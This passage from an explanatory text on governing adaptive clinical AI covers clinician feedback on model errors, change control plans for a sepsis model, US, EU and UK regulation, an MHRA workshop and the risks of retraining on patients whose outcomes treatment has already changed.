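Specific feedback is clearly better than a bare rejection. For every 100 errors, it resolved about 49 more than a bare rejection did, but new unsafe elements followed in about 10 more cases. Only 39.6% of the specifically corrected cases had the error fixed, an acceptable next decision and no new unsafe problem within two stages. Corrections written in ordinary prose worked about as well as those in a structured form, so a doctor would not need a special template.

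The corrections themselves rarely introduced a risk, but Chen and colleagues think systems sometimes kept applying them after the facts behind them had changed. Suppose a model omits an antibiotic on Monday and the doctor writes, "Start vancomycin at the full dose, since his kidneys are working normally." On Tuesday the patient's kidneys are failing, but the model repeats Monday's dose. The doctor could reduce this risk by adding "until the next kidney result", though nobody seems to have tested whether that works. Either way, someone should check the next two outputs after a correction as carefully as the first.

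These figures are a limited guide to intensive care. Most of the patients had heart problems, and the replayed cases had no results for tests that the real doctors never ordered. Clinicians also disagreed a lot about what counted as potentially harmful. A language model used as a judge rated 50.0% of decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% for the clinicians, so a hospital that uses a second model to screen outputs should expect many false alarms.

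Correcting one conversation leaves the system unchanged for the next patient. If the same omission keeps appearing, the system supervisor has to change the instructions the model receives in every case, or ask the vendor for a new version.

### Control over learning and control during use

A person can control an adaptive system by approving each new version before it reaches patients, or by overriding and stopping it while it runs. The chapter *Artificial Intelligence* in *Software as a Medical Device*, a book from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, stresses that a system with one of these controls does not necessarily have the other. It also describes three ways a model can change.

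| How the model changes | Who approves the new model before use | What staff can do during use |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer releases a new locked version | The manufacturer | Override it, stop it, or adjust the threshold if the design allows |
| Someone retrains it for the site and then locks it | A named person, such as a clinician or engineer | The same, and return to an earlier state or the factory default |
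| It learns continuously within the manufacturer's limits | Nobody | Override or stop it |

The second arrangement would suit a hospital that has started measuring two extra blood markers of infection. If the manufacturer has shown that its sepsis model can use them, the hospital may follow the manufacturer's procedure to retrain the model on them. If the hospital goes beyond that procedure, for example by retraining an adult model for children, it takes on the manufacturer's legal responsibilities under European device law.

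An emergency stop is weak protection against bad learning. A doctor can stop a continuously learning pump when a dose looks wrong, but cannot tell from one dose that the pump has become slightly worse at treating older patients. The pump may also behave differently when it is restarted the next day. In intensive care, where a small error can harm many patients before anyone notices, a named person should approve each new version of any model that influences treatment.

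### A change control plan, step by step

A predetermined change control plan lets a regulator authorise a change before the manufacturer makes it. In the United States, a 2022 law allows manufacturers to make changes covered by an approved plan without a new application. Paulsen (2024), in *Approaches for managing changes for AI-enabled devices*, explains that under the FDA's approach a plan describes the changes, gives a protocol for making and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Paulsen's slides describe the draft guidance, but King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* calls the final version of December 2024 largely consistent with it. The current version is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

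In an invented example, a manufacturer wants to retrain a sepsis model once a year. Version 4.0 is in use.

The description says that version 4.1 will use the same measurements, cover the same adult patients and still predict whether sepsis will develop within 12 hours. Only the model's weights will change. A person will start each update, and every hospital will get the same model. Extending the model to children or letting it order antibiotics would change its intended use, so the plan could not include either change.

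Under the protocol, the manufacturer first collects records from eight hospitals, using the same definition of sepsis as before. It uses six hospitals for training and reserves the other two for testing, so the people who train the model never see the test patients. The test set has 5,000 hospital stays, 400 of them with sepsis, including 150 in patients over 75.

Next come the acceptance limits, which the manufacturer has to set before it sees any results.

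| Measure | Version 4.0 | Limit for a new version | Version 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases caught | 260 of 400 (65%) | At least 65% | 280 of 400 (70%) |
| Correct alerts | 260 of 1,300 (20%) | At least 20% | 280 of 1,270 (22%) |
| Actual cases divided by predicted cases | 1.15 | 0.90 to 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Cases caught in patients over 75 | 90 of 150 (60%) | At least 57% | 78 of 150 (52%) |

Version 4.1 is better overall but fails because it misses 12 more cases in older patients. Chance might explain some of those additional misses, but the limit requires the manufacturer to find out. The manufacturer retrains the model with more older patients and tests version 4.2 on fresh data. If the manufacturer kept retesting on the same 5,000 stays, some version would eventually pass by luck.

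Suppose version 4.2 passes. The manufacturer releases it in stages:

1. Each hospital runs 4.2 silently for four weeks beside 4.0. In the 20-bed unit, 4.0 should give about 112 alerts in that time. The clinical lead reviews every patient whom only one of the two versions flagged.
2. If the hospital's AI committee approves, one unit starts using 4.2 and nurses get a one-page summary of what has changed.
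3. After eight weeks without a serious problem, the rest of the hospital follows. Version 4.0 keeps running silently until then.

The plan also states when to go back to version 4.0. For example, the unit does so within an hour if weekly alerts exceed 44, the limit from its silent trial, and nobody can quickly find a harmless reason. The lead tells the manufacturer, which checks whether other hospitals have the same problem.

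The impact assessment compares each change with the unmodified device and considers the combined effect of all the changes. Otherwise, small losses could add up. If each yearly update were allowed to catch three percentage points fewer cases in older patients than the previous version, five updates could lower the share caught from 60% to 45% without breaking a limit. The manufacturer should therefore also compare every version with the one the regulator first authorised.

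A continuously learning model is harder to fit into such a plan. According to Paulsen, the FDA would probably consider how specific the planned changes can be, the limits on automatic updates, and how the manufacturer will monitor performance at different sites and inform users. A manufacturer cannot publish test results for a version that does not exist yet, so the FDA would have to rely mostly on the limits.

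### American, European and British rules

The three jurisdictions differ mainly in how much certainty a plan gives the manufacturer.

| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status of change plans | In law, with detailed FDA guidance | The AI Act recognises changes planned at the first assessment | Not yet formally part of device law, though the regulator supports them |
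| Effect | No new application for each covered change | A planned change is not a "substantial modification" under the Act | Even a limited change may require reassessment |
| Main uncertainty | How far a plan can cover continuous learning | What counts as "substantial" | What counts as "significant" |

Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the American guidance also explains which changes still need a new application. Few manufacturers used predetermined change control plans at first. Carvalho (2025) found in *Predetermined Change Control Plans* that only 15 of the 1,016 AI devices the FDA had authorised by the end of 2024 had one.

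Carvalho criticises the EU's rules for lacking a clear definition of a substantial modification, and notes that the AI Act requires the European Commission to write guidelines on this. Until the Act's duties for medical devices begin in August 2028, manufacturers follow EU device law, which requires a new assessment before they release a significant change.

A plan limits what a manufacturer may release but does not test the new version on a particular hospital's patients, so a hospital in any of the three places still needs its own approval step. A contract that lets the vendor install updates automatically would remove that step.

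### What the AI Airlock workshop found

At a workshop on 11 February 2026, the British regulator tested a draft flowchart for deciding when a change to medical AI is significant enough to need reassessment. People from industry, the health service, universities and regulators took part. The workshop was a structured discussion, although its title includes the word "simulation", and nobody ran a system or measured its effect on patients.

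Participants applied their ideas to three real products: a language model that summarises patients' notes for the NHS, a tool used in pharmacies to help assess possible skin cancers, and a research tool that helps identify inherited eye diseases. Users of the flowchart first decide whether a change affects the product's intended purpose, then identify what has changed in the product or model, and then consider what effect the change could have.

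The main finding was that the size of a technical change is a poor guide to its importance. Moving a decimal point on a screen is trivial to program but could lead someone to give ten times the right dose. Participants agreed that extending a product from adults to children would probably be significant. They thought a plan could often cover refinements to the instructions given to a language model, but usually not a switch to a new version of the underlying model. If a vendor changes that model without telling the hospital, the hospital may therefore be using a product that needs reassessment.

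MHRA also reports that participants thought a plan should exclude any change that nobody can adequately monitor. They suggested treating a decline in human checking as a change that needs managing, even when the software stays the same. For example, if doctors used to spend 40 seconds on each summary and now spend five, the risk to patients has changed.

The report is not official policy. It records the views of informed people, who did not agree on how many changes should involve the regulator or how many small changes add up to a new product, and it does not show which rules work. Its demand for agreed thresholds, version control and a way to return to an earlier version is sensible, and hospitals can write all three into contracts without waiting for British law to change.

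### The retraining trap

Retraining on recent patients can make a good model worse, because treatment has altered their outcomes. Feng and colleagues mention TREWS, a real sepsis warning system in which this could happen. It prompted doctors to order antibiotics sooner, and researchers linked it to fewer deaths. A model retrained on the patients it helped to save might wrongly learn that such patients are at low risk.

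Suppose 40% of patients with a certain pattern of results deteriorate without early treatment. The model raises an alert when the predicted risk is above 30%. As in the earlier example, doctors treat 80 of every 100 flagged patients, and treatment prevents half of the deteriorations among those 80. For simplicity, suppose also that doctors treat nobody early without an alert, and that each version of the model learns only from patients treated under the previous version.

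| Version | Risk it learns | Alert? | Patients who deteriorate, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, trained before anyone used the model | 40% | Yes | 24 |
| 2, trained on version 1's patients | 24% | No | 40 |
| 3, trained on version 2's patients | 40% | Yes | 24 |

With version 2, 16 more patients in every 100 come to harm because it learned from data in which version 1 had already reduced the harm. Mixing old and new data weakens this effect but does not remove it. If half the data were old and half new, the model would estimate a risk of 32% for these patients and keep raising alerts. But for patients with a true risk of 35%, it would estimate 28% and stop raising them.

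The usual acceptance tests can make the wrong version look better. On version 1's patients, version 2 looks perfectly calibrated because it predicts 24 deteriorations per 100 patients and 24 happen, while version 1 predicts 40 and so seems to overestimate the risk. A manufacturer that relied on this test would replace the version that was protecting patients.

The original silent trial can reveal the mistake because nobody acted on the model's outputs. Among those patients, 40 deteriorated. Version 1 predicts 40 deteriorations, but version 2 predicts only 24. Silent-trial data become less useful as medicine changes, so a hospital cannot depend on them indefinitely. The hospital can also record who received early treatment and train the model to estimate what would happen without that treatment, using comparable untreated patients. This has the same weakness as monitoring untreated patients,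 because if doctors treat nearly everyone the model flags, few untreated patients remain to learn from.

Retraining can also cause the opposite error. When alerts prompt the antibiotic orders that help to define sepsis, more patients appear to have sepsis, and a model retrained on these extra apparent cases may raise even more alerts.

### How often to update

The argument for frequent updates is that hospitals change, and a locked model cannot adapt to a new laboratory method or a new kind of patient. In the UCSF test on surgical patients, the chart raised an alarm for the locked model but not for the one that kept retraining, although that test was too weak to settle the question.

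However, every update makes some of what staff know about the system out of date. Evidence about the old version may also not apply to the new one, and a small unit collects evidence slowly. The 20-bed unit had 40 sepsis cases in its 100-day silent trial, so it would have about 12 in a month. If a new version caught 8 of the 12, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 86%. In a small unit, the most sensitive cumulative sum chart described earlier takes about nine weeks to detect a fall in positive predictive value from 30% to 20%. With monthly updates, the unit would have installed two more versions before the chart raised an alarm, and would not know which version had caused the problem.

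Pooling results across many hospitals makes faster updates easier to test and is the best argument for letting manufacturers rather than single hospitals retrain models. Pooling does not help with faults that depend on one hospital's equipment or practices.

For now, a locked model with one or two planned updates a year is probably the best choice for most intensive care units. Units should update sooner when someone has found a specific fault, such as BEACON's scores falling as laboratory results aged, and can show that the new version corrects it. If performance falls between updates and nobody knows why, the unit should restrict or suspend the model while it investigates, because retraining on recent data may only hide the cause.
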